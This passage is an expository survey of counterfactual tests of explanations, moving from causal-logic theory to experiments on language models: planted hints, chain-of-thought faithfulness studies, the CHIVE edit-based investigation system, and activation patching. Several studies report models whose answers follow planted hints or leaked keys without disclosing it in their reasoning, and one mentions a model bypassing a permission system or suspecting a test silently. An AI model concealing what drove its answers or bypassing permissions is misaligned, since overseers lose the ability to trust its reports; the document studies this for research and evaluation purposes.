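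That paper is about models that edit pictures to show what would have been different, and composition can easily fail in these models. A tester can check composition by requesting an edit that changes nothing and seeing whether the picture stays the same. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests also comparing several edits made one at a time with the same edits made together. It warns that passing these tests doesn't show that the edits are causally correct. A tester who uses software to make a swap could run the same checks on that software.

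A complete logic needs a little more than the three principles. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) notes that Pearl sometimes presents composition and effectiveness as sufficient when there is no feedback. The full system also needs axioms stating that every variable has exactly one value, along with the ordinary rules of logic.

### When no equations fit the outcomes

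Ibeling and Icard work out which tables of potential outcomes could have come from structural equations. They start from what they call a Rubin causal model, a table of outcomes with a probability for each unit. The table satisfies effectiveness but may omit some outcomes. They prove that structural equations can reproduce it if and only if we can fill in the missing outcomes so that composition and reversibility hold everywhere. A table whose existing entries obey these principles can still fail this condition, because every way of filling in the missing outcomes may break one of them.

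They also show how a table can come to violate composition. Their example has a variable with three values, which we can interpret as owning nothing, owning a house and owning land. Dana owns a house, and another bank gives her a loan. It would have refused her if she had owned land instead. Being refused wouldn't have changed what she owned. Nothing is wrong so far, but suppose we now merge houses and land into the single value "owner":

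owner(Dana) = yes, D(Dana) = accept, D(Dana; owner = yes) = reject

Composition requires the last decision to be "accept". Reversibility fails too. Dana would be refused if she were an owner, and she would be an owner if she were refused. Under reversibility, these two facts imply that the bank actually refused her, but it did not.

To a tester, this would look like a vacuous swap that flips the output, because Dana and the reference applicant are both recorded as owners. In fact, the swap gave her land. If the original table had also included the decision for Dana with a house, the merged table couldn't exist, because D(Dana; owner = yes) would have to be both "accept" and "reject".

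Ibeling and Icard prove that every failure to fit structural equations can be explained this way. Any table can be obtained by merging variables or values in a more detailed table that equations can reproduce. So when a vacuous swap flips an output, it makes sense to look for a difference between the inputs that the list of features leaves out. The theorem guarantees only that some more detailed description would work, so it can't be used to identify that difference.

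Their formal language can express probabilities of potential outcomes, add and multiply them, and compare the results. This allows claims about groups as well as about Alice. Suppose again that half the population is male, a tenth own property, nine in ten have jobs, and the features are independent. Employed women who rent make up 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 40.5% of the population, and ownership would get each of them a loan. Rejected renters of all kinds make up 49.5%. So about 82% of rejected renters would have got the loan if they had owned property:

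P(D(u; owner = yes) = accept | D(u) = reject, owner(u) = no) ≈ 0.82

For this language, Ibeling and Icard prove that standard axioms for probabilities, together with effectiveness, yield exactly the statements that hold in every Rubin causal model with effective interventions. Adding composition and reversibility yields exactly the statements that hold in every structural causal model whose interventions each have one solution. So in this language, structural equations add only composition and reversibility to a table of outcomes.

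Statisticians may also rely on composition without saying so. When some patients in a trial don't follow their assignment, researchers often estimate the drug's effect on those who do by dividing the effect of assignment on recovery by the effect of assignment on taking the drug. They assume that nobody does the opposite of what the doctors tell them, and that assignment affects recovery only through the drug. Ibeling and Icard construct a family of tables that satisfy both assumptions and agree on everything an experiment could measure. The calculation gives 1/2 for every table, but the true effect ranges from 1/2 to 3/4. The calculation also requires that setting only the drug has the same result as setting the drug and the assignment together. With composition, this follows from the assumption that assignment works only through the drug.

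### Equations and closest worlds

Galles and Pearl claimed that their equations, when they contain no feedback, place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those of Lewis's closest worlds. Halpern found their argument faulty but showed that a version of the claim is correct for recursive models, in which we can order the variables so that none depends on a later one. We can treat each assignment of values to the variables as a world, then rank the worlds so that the closest one where X = x is the solution of the equations after we set X to x. The same formulas are true in the causal model and in the ranking. We can also recover equations from a ranking if it has a matching order of variables. The result doesn't cover conditionals with "or" in the "if" part.

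The loan models are all recursive, so either approach can describe them if we choose the right ranking. According to *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Galles and Pearl ranked worlds by the number of interventions needed to get from one to another. In the original loan example, this number is the Hamming distance between files. In the town, making Alice an owner outside the center takes one intervention, because her address follows, but making her an owner in the center takes two. The count also breaks the tie for the applicant whose debt we raise, because letting her ratio rise takes one intervention, while keeping it low by raising her income takes two.

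Some rankings match no equations. Halpern's example has three yes-or-no variables, which could stand for whether a person has moved to the country, has a car and has a house. In the actual world, all three are "no". In the closest alternative, she has moved but has neither a car nor a house, and in the next closest, she has moved and has both. So if she moved, she would have no car. But if she moved and had a house, she would have a car, and if she moved and had a car, she would have a house. Reversibility then implies that she would have a car if she moved, which contradicts the ranking.

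Conversely, some equations match no ranking. Suppose three switches are all off. Turning on switch 1 turns on 2 but not 3, turning on 2 turns on 3 but not 1, and turning on 3 turns on 1 but not 2. Halpern gives equations that behave this way and have exactly one solution after every intervention. Suppose a ranking matched them, and take a closest world where at least one switch is on. If switch 1 is on in that world, it is also a closest world where 1 is on, so 2 must be on too. That makes it a closest world where 2 is on, so 3 must be on. But 3 must be off in every closest world where 1 is on. Starting with 2 or 3 leads to the same contradiction.

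So neither approach is more general than the other. This probably matters little for testing models, because the switches involve feedback, and Halpern knows of no interesting real situation that requires such equations.

### Causes without structural equations

Two papers from 2025 define causes using conditionals instead of interventions. In *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), Halpern and Pass adapt a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition so that it works in any framework with counterfactual conditionals. Roughly, A is a cause of B if three conditions hold:

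- A and B are both true.
- There is some true statement C such that if A were false and C still true, B would be false.
- A contains nothing superfluous.

Since C has to be true, we can no longer take away Bob's property before testing whether his sex mattered. Under the later definition, his sex alone is not a cause of his acceptance. His job is a cause, and so is the combination of his sex and his property. These are the same sets of features as his contrastive explanations. The match holds whenever the features directly determine a single output, because keeping the other features at their actual values then means not changing them.

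The definition depends on how we interpret "if A were false". In structural equations, Halpern and Pass take it to mean that some other values of the variables in A would give the result. In Lewis's account, it refers to the closest worlds where A is false. The two readings agree for a single yes-or-no feature, but not for Bob's combination. The closest inputs in which he is not a male owner change only his sex or only his property, and the model accepts both. Lewis's reading gives the right result if we let C be "Bob is a male owner or a female renter". C is true of Bob, and if it stayed true but he were not a male owner, he would be a female renter, whom the model rejects. Halpern and Pass allow such "or" statements and prove that the two approaches then identify the same causes in recursive models.

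The "some other value" reading has odd consequences when a variable can take more than two values. Suppose X can be 0, 1 or 2, Y always equals X, and X is actually 0. Then "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" are both true. They can't both be true on Lewis's account. Halpern and Pass concede that their reading seems somewhat ad hoc.

Halpern and Pass also describe a man in a room with a ticking bomb, which he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. On the "some other value" reading, running away caused the explosion, because one of the codes he could have entered would have prevented it. On the closest-world reading without "or" statements, whether running away was a cause depends on which code he would have tried. This second reading seems more reasonable if he doesn't know the code, but Halpern and Pass think the first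 may be better if the code has only one digit.

Features with a huge number of possible values, such as a paragraph of free text, resemble the long code. At least one replacement will almost always change the output, so we learn little from knowing that one exists.

Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues keep Lewis's conditionals but build the causal rules into the worlds, so that each world, or state, consists of facts and the rules they obey. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule the other keeps and changes no fact the other leaves unchanged. Some pairs of states can't be compared this way. In one of the closest states where Alice owns property, the bank's rule still holds and the model accepts her. In another, the rule no longer applies and she is still rejected. So we can say only that she might be accepted if she owned property. To say that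 she would be, we have to add that the bank's rule stays in force and that she keeps her job.

This apparent drawback lets Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues define causes without first choosing which variables to hold fixed. In the earlier example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock might have missed, because a state where it misses breaks one more rule but keeps the fact that his rock doesn't hit the bottle. The bottle might therefore have survived, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause. If Billy hadn't thrown, nothing else would have needed to change, so the bottle would still have broken. They prove that their definition agrees with Halpern's interventionist one whenever the rules contain no feedback. Checking whether a formula of their language is true of a given state is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every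 case.

### A distance, equations or a table

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that structural equations and potential outcomes are formally equivalent under common assumptions. However, *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) explains that the potential-outcome framework starts with the functions that give each unit's outcomes, while the structural framework derives those functions from equations.

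| What we supply | "If Alice owned property", original model | "If Alice owned property", variant in the town |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming distance and a list of possible inputs | accept | reject if the list leaves out owners in the center, otherwise accept |
| Equations | accept | reject if the address depends on ownership, otherwise accept |
| A table of outcomes | accept | whatever the table contains |

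A table requires the least theory but the most entries. Each of the four features can keep its value, become "yes" or become "no", so every applicant has 3⁴ = 81 potential decisions, and the sixteen applicants have 1,296. In the original example, these entries only repeat the outputs for the sixteen files, and a single equation replaces them all. With people instead of files, most entries would be unknown.

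A distance is the easiest to supply because the same formula works for any model. But it gave the right answer in the town only because we had removed the impossible inputs. With equations we can skip that step, but we have to find out which features depend on which. We can read the relevant equation off the program for a swap on a file, or run the program instead, but for Alice's address we need to know about the housing market.

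## Editing prompts to test explanations of language models

A prompt to a language model isn't divided into entries like the bank's form, so it is less clear what to change when testing an explanation. Suppose Alice applies by letter, the bank asks a chatbot for advice, and the chatbot recommends rejection. The clerk again says that this is because Alice doesn't own property. To test the claim, the clerk could delete the sentence about her rented apartment, rewrite it so that she owns the apartment, or add a line about a house elsewhere. The chatbot may respond differently to each edit.

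The tester usually has to write the reference input for a prompt and so decide what counts as one feature, which could be a word, a fact or the order of the paragraphs. An edit also tends to change more than the tester wants. For example, changing Alice from a tenant to an owner may make a later remark about her landlord nonsensical.

The output also varies between runs, because a language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes from the text so far. The same letter can therefore lead to a rejection on one run and an acceptance on the next. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence that a model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what produced the output. Instead, the tester compares how often the chatbot recommends rejection for each version of the letter, and counts a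 large enough change in that rate as a flip.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can add a feature to a prompt themselves, which avoids arguments about what the feature is. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the right answers or an answer attributed to an authority. These features influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

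The prompt with the hint is our base input, and the same prompt without the hint is our reference input. If removing the hint changes the answer, the answer depended on the hint. The researchers then check the chain of thought for any mention of this dependence.

Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to twelve open-weight reasoning models, which are models trained to write long chains of thought. Each model answered every question once without a hint and six times with different hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor believed this option was right, and another said that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted option. This happened 10,276 times with the five hints that added text. (The sixth only reordered the options.)

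Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's rates were higher, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, acknowledged the hints in 74.8% of Young's cases. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that the two studies judged acknowledgment differently.

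The method used to detect acknowledgments can greatly change how many are found. For the hint about the professor, Young's main judge, another language model, found an acknowledgment in 53.9% of cases. A second procedure, which accepted any chain of thought that contained certain phrases and sent only the rest to a panel of judges, found one in 97.3%. A model can mention the professor without saying that the professor's opinion decided the answer, so a reader needs to know whether a study counted any mention or only statements that the opinion decided the answer.

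Users who see only the final answer learn even less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers.

Young ran each prompt once, with settings that make the output as repeatable as possible. On questions where a model was nearly undecided, some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) instead treats a hint as shifting the distribution of answers. It describes rerunning the model from different points in its reasoning to find the sentences through which the hint affects the answer.

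Hints can also reach a model indirectly, for example in an email that it retrieves with a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models with cues that revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning. They measured how often a model that followed the preference wrote in its chain of thought that it had decided to do so. All 15 models did this less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same words appeared in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

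Another test compared a plain summary of the preference with raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. All the models disclosed their decision less often with the raw material. But this edit changes the wording, the format and the amount of inference required at once, so we can't tell which of them matters. The comparison between tool and user message is better controlled, although it also adds a tool call to the conversation.

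Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought has to compress a lot of computation into a short text, so it will leave things out. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the chains of thought classified as unfaithful by hint tests were faithful by other measures.

This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", since the clerk's explanation of Alice's first rejection was also true but incomplete. But some people read chains of thought to catch a model relying on a leaked answer key. An explanation that leaves out the key may be true and still be useless to them.

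### Behavior that nobody planted

A hint test covers only influences that a researcher thought of beforehand. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, start from odd behavior in ordinary conversations and edit the prompts to find out what causes it. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, 30 times each.
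2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a response shows the behavior.
3. **Investigate.** An agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how the rate of the behavior changes.
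4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a script that contained a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to, but not including, its first parameter, then adds the second. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma said that it returns a number from 2 to 9, and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. The agent also tried other edits:

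| Edit | Responses with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" changes, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changes, to "offset" | 7% |
| "max" and "min" become "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| The rest of the script is removed | 93% |

The names "max" and "min" suggest the limits of a range, and this apparently influences the model more than the arithmetic does. Changing either name alone removes most of the mistakes, just as changing either Alice's sex or her ownership gets her the loan. The new names also matter, since "a" and "b" nearly eliminate the mistake, while "upper" and "lower" leave it in more than half of the responses.

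The yes-or-no question stays the same throughout an investigation, so the agent can't redefine the mistake. But a response that never mentions the range counts as free of the mistake. An edit could therefore lower the rate just by leading Gemma to talk about something else.

Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured rates, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation, they take up to four claims that a certain edit changes the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the rate changed by at least 50 points and false if it changed by at most 15, and leave out everything in between.

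The gap between the thresholds makes sense given the sample size. With 30 responses to each prompt, the standard error of the difference between two rates can be as high as 13 points, so chance could easily move a result across a single cutoff. One drawback is that an edit eliminating a behavior found in 40% of responses doesn't count as true, because the rate can fall by only 40 points.

Three filters then remove unsuitable claims:

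- A judge model discards claims with only a vague mechanism. For example, the hero of a story may change from Sarah to Anna after almost any small change to the prompt.
- An agent carries out each edit again from a short description, such as "change the athlete to a musician". About 90% of claims survive this. The filter guards against hidden versions of an edit, because two people could follow the same description in different ways.
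- Another judge removes confounded edits, which change several things at once. This again leaves about 90%.

For Gemma, applying the filters and balancing the numbers of true and false claims reduced the set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The remaining behaviors have tidier causes than usual, but the main results were the same without the filters.

### What 26 and 1 out of 30 leave open

We can only give a range for how many of the responses in which Gemma made the mistake would have been free of it if the parameters had been called "a" and "b". This is because Gemma can give different outputs for the same file. If it always gave the same output, one more run with the new names would settle the question.

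Let's treat 26/30 and 1/30 as the exact probabilities of the mistake under the two prompts. We can think of each run as having two potential outcomes, one with the original names and one with the new names. Let b be the probability that a run would contain the mistake under both. The share of mistaken responses that the edit would have prevented is then

(26/30 − b) / (26/30)

Since only 1/30 of runs contain the mistake with the new names, b is at most 1/30, which gives a share of 25/26, or about 96%. But b could also be 0, in which case the share is 1. These two possibilities look like this for every 30 runs:

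| Mistake occurs with | Share 25/26 | Share 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of names | 1 | 0 |
| Only "max" and "min" | 25 | 26 |
| Only "a" and "b" | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 4 | 3 |

In the right-hand column, the new names prevent every old mistake but cause one that the old names would have avoided. Both columns give 26 mistakes with the original prompt and 1 with the edited prompt. The experiment collects responses to the two prompts separately, so no response to one is paired with a particular response to the other. More responses would improve the estimates of the two mistake rates but would never show how the mistakes overlap.

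We could pair responses to the original and edited prompts by using the same random numbers for both. However, sampling programs can turn random numbers into words in different ways without changing any word's probability, and these would pair the responses differently. The exact share of responses that change would therefore depend partly on the program.

In general, if the mistake has probability p before the edit and q after it, the share prevented lies between

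max(0, (p − q)/p) and min(1, (1 − q)/p)

The range is narrow for the renamed parameters because that edit removed nearly all the mistakes. Adding a comment reduced them only from 26 to 22, so the comment would have prevented between 4 and 8 of the 26, or 15% to 31%. If a behavior occurs half the time both before and after an edit, the share prevented could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the edit might change no responses or reverse every one. So when Karvonen and colleagues label a claim false, the label means that the edit hardly changed the rate. Individual responses may still have changed in both directions.

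The probabilities are also only estimates, based on 30 responses to each prompt. Their 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 96% for the original prompt and from 0.1% to 17% for the edited one. At the least favorable ends of these intervals, 69% and 17%, the edit would still have prevented about three quarters of the mistakes.

### Do tools that read activations help?

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to evaluate tools that are supposed to explain what happens inside a model. Their standard is counterfactual simulatability, which means that a good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. They showed a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation and a claim about an edit, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, the predictor could also use one of three tools that read activations, the numbers a network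 computes while it processes text:

- an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words;
- a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into components with short labels.

The predictor could not edit the prompt or intervene on the activations, since that would have come close to running the experiment.

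None of the tools helped. The score was the chance that a random true claim would get a higher probability than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. For claims about Gemma, the predictor scored 0.814 without tools and 0.810, 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but the conversation given to the predictor already included both. The predictor needed the connection between them, which the natural-language autoencoder's explanations stated explicitly for only 3 of 479 claims in which the edit changed the behavior.

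The autoencoder's descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one conversation, Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" on the streaming site Twitch, although the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma had copied the name from a default value in an unrelated tool's description, and the behavior disappeared when the agent changed that value. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers. The predictor's answer was that Gemma had picked a celebrity and that the default value didn't matter. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had slightly favored the right answer.

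One defense of such tools is that they are better for coming up with hypotheses than for testing them, but a test on four published cases suggests that the natural-language autoencoder's hypotheses were not hard to think of. Karvonen and colleagues took cases in which the autoencoder had suggested a cause for a behavior, and described each behavior to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, the models named it among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The evidence is limited because there were only four cases and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers.

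Karvonen and colleagues call their evaluation a proxy because anyone who can run the model could try the edit directly. Anthropic, where three of them work, uses such tools when the answer is harder to check, such as whether a model suspected a test without saying so. Those behaviors are often more sophisticated than a coding mistake and may be easier to recognize in the activations. The claims also tend to be about what the model believed rather than what it would have done with a different prompt.

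But a claim of the first kind often implies one of the second. Evidence from a tool that a model saw its bypass of a permission system as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the system otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence. That seems to me the right default for these three tools, since they failed in the cases where someone could check.

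### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

The same claims can serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model one of its own conversations and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on about 40,000. Both became much better at predicting the effects of edits in new investigations, and were about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations.

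The models also improved on hint tests, which weren't part of the training. In one of these, a user asks whether someone behaved badly and gives an opinion. Before training, the smaller model always predicted that its verdict would change without the opinion. After training, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the verdict did change and 9% of those where it didn't. The larger model never predicted a change before training, and afterward it did so in only 11% of the cases where the verdict changed.

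Karvonen and colleagues tested whether trained models have some access to their own workings that an outsider lacks. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of such access. However, Belinda Li and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction with the same two models and planted hints, and nobody has settled why the results differ. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) also reports that when training shifts a model's behavior, its predictions about itself follow the new behavior, even though the training examples describe the old one.

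Training models to explain their behavior in their own words worked less well. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently named specific edits that often did not have the claimed effect.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained the chain of thought instead. They rewarded a model when a second model could read its reasoning and correctly predict its answer to a changed question. With planted hints, the second model's score rose by 35 points. With more general changes, such as asking about a mixture of gases instead of minerals, it rose by only 2. The training also did not carry over to hints that argued against an answer instead of for one. Good results on hint tests may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model explains itself elsewhere.

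### Models that write their own counterfactuals

The model being tested can also propose the edit. Researchers ask it to change the input so that its answer would be different, then give it the edited input and check whether its answer changes.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven models to revise prompts so that their own answers would change to a given target. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B correctly answered 16 to a word problem about a box of sweets, and was then asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. The model changed a weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26 to the revised problem. On math problems like this, most models gave the target answer for fewer than 10% of their revisions.

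The success rate was much higher when the model could still see the earlier conversation, including the target. For Gemma 2 27B, it rose from 6% to 85%. The second run therefore has to be in a new conversation. Otherwise, the tester has changed both the problem and the context, and the model may just be repeating the number it was asked to aim for.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also tested whether the edits were as small as possible. They described people and houses using two to four features and ran each model on every combination of values, so they knew the nearest input with a different answer. Without further instructions, the models' edits nearly always changed their answers, but were far larger than necessary. When OpenAI's o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset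 46% of the time, which reveals almost nothing about the point at which its answer changes.

When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest possible edit, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the share of edits that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%. Randomness doesn't explain this, because 91% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits failed with all 50 wordings of the income question that the researchers tried.

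More recent results look better for large models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed a model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but free text can be edited in too many ways to list, so we don't know whether a smaller edit would have been enough. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies.

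Kalyvas and colleagues found that when a model was asked to name the key evidence before editing, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often. An edit can thus look more sensible to a human reader while being worse evidence of what the model's answer depends on.

### Is prediction a fair standard?

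Some of the same researchers defend prediction as a test of explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, worry that hint tests stop working once models are good enough to ignore the hints. They instead give a predictor a question, a model's answer and a similar question, and compare how well it predicts the second answer with and without the model's explanation of the first. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

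(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% scores 25%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve. So the principle can't be the only thing that decided the first answer.

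In contrast, Karvonen and colleagues found that the explanations of untrained models did not help predictors. The two results are compatible. Mayne and colleagues used short lists of attributes, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, where a model can easily say which ones it considers important. CHIVE looks for surprising behavior in long conversations, where the cause may be a word that nobody would suspect.

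The score depends on which edits the tester chooses. Mayne and colleagues criticize tests that change only one concept at a time, because they can miss interactions between concepts, and tests that insert random words, because they produce unnatural text. An edited question can also differ so much from the original that the explanation is not enough to predict the answer. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it would say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, we also need to know how much it believes a dollar bill weighs. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that explanations helped both people and language models make predictions, but that the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers built the new questions.

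The score also depends on the predictor. A true explanation gets no credit if the predictor would have guessed right without it. Prediction is therefore a reasonable way to compare explanations for a given audience, but a poor way to decide whether a particular explanation is true. If the explanation names a feature, editing that feature and running the model is a better test.

Karvonen and colleagues give an example in which this was easy. A user asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and in its reasoning it said the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show was just as famous there, so its fame wasn't enough to explain the choice. Fame may still have played a part, and testing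 that would require putting an obscure show first.

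## Swapping values inside the network

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues evaluated only read a network's activations, and they didn't help predict what an edit would do. Someone with access to the network can also overwrite an activation and let the computation continue. This applies the swap test inside the network instead of to the file.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To find out where a model handles the landmark:

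1. Run the model on the reference input, "The Louvre is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base input, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activation at one chosen place with the saved one.
3. See how far the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris" have moved.
4. Repeat for other places in the network.

Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. Let h(x) be the activation at the chosen place and g the rest of the computation, so that f(x) = g(x, h(x)). The swap is a flip if

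g(x, h(r)) ≠ g(x, h(x))

The function g still depends on the base input x because other activations carry information about x past the chosen place. If we replaced all the activations in a layer, nothing after that layer would depend on x, and the output would be f(r). An informative swap therefore replaces only part of a layer.

The reference input determines what patching can find. If the reference is an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, patching finds where the model handles the language. If the two prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds where the model handles the politician, but not the components that make the answer a country. Those components have the same values in both runs, so swapping them changes nothing, just as giving Alice Bob's employment status changes nothing.

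### "Male or owner" as a single value

Suppose the bank's program works in two steps:

h = male or owner

output = accept if employed and h, otherwise reject

For Bob, h is "yes", and for Alice it is "no". If we put Alice's h into Bob's run, the second step receives "employed" and an h of "no", so it rejects him. Yet swapping any single input feature between Bob and Alice leaves his output unchanged. Swapping h changes the output because h combines the two redundant features, so we don't need a contingency or a search through pairs.

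Internal swaps can also distinguish between programs that follow the same rule. Here is another way to write the bank's program:

a = employed and male

b = employed and owner

output = accept if a or b, otherwise reject

This program accepts exactly the same applicants. But if we put Alice's a into Bob's run, he still gets the loan because his b is still "yes", and he also gets it if we replace only his b. The explanation that the model first works out whether an applicant is male or an owner, and then combines the result with employment, is true of the first program but false of the second. No test that only changes files could show this difference, because both programs give the same output for every file.

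### What the test assumes about h

Using the test this way requires knowing where the network stores h and what the value there means. A single swap between Alice and Bob is weak evidence about the meaning, because a place that stored the finished decision would give the same result, since Alice's decision is "reject". We can tell the two apart by putting the value for Carl, an unemployed man, into Bob's run. Bob still gets his loan if the place stores "male or owner", but loses it if the place stores the decision. The claim about h predicts the result for each of the 256 ways to choose a base and a reference from the sixteen applicants.

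*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of such claims. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if swapping a variable's value in the algorithm always has the same result as swapping the corresponding activations in the network. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. An algorithm can leave out detail and still pass. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a learning method that programmers can implement in many ways.

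The network must also represent h separately from everything else. Single neurons rarely correspond to one concept, so researchers often look for a direction, a weighted combination of many activations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a direction by adjusting a rotation of the activations until swapping values along one or a few of the new axes produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

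But DAS can look for a variable such as "male or owner" only after a person has proposed it, along with the algorithm that uses it. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that defining the variables is a subjective step that comes before any causal inference.

### Causes that single swaps miss

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that research on neural networks has inherited two problems from counterfactual theories of causation, one of which is redundancy. Suppose either of two neurons can push a third close to its maximum on its own. Turning off just one hardly affects the third, so someone who tests neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters. The values a and b in Bob's run are redundant in the same way.

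The best-documented cases involve backup components. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", a model should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads, which are components that move information between words, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When researchers disable these heads, others that had been doing little take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup heads restored about 70% of the lost effect. A test therefore still detects the original heads but understates their importance. It detects the backup heads only if someone disables the originals first, which is a contingency in the sense used earlier.

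Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found the other kind of redundancy in large language models, where several components are active at once and each is enough to produce the effect alone. More often, each component adds something measurable to the effect. Mueller also objects to accepting a few missed causes in order to test fewer combinations, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then keep missing the same kinds.

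One remedy is to swap in both directions, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend. "Noising" puts values from a run without the behavior into a run that has it, and shows which values are necessary to maintain it. "Denoising" does the reverse, and shows which values are sufficient to restore it. If the behavior is acceptance, the two bank programs give opposite results:

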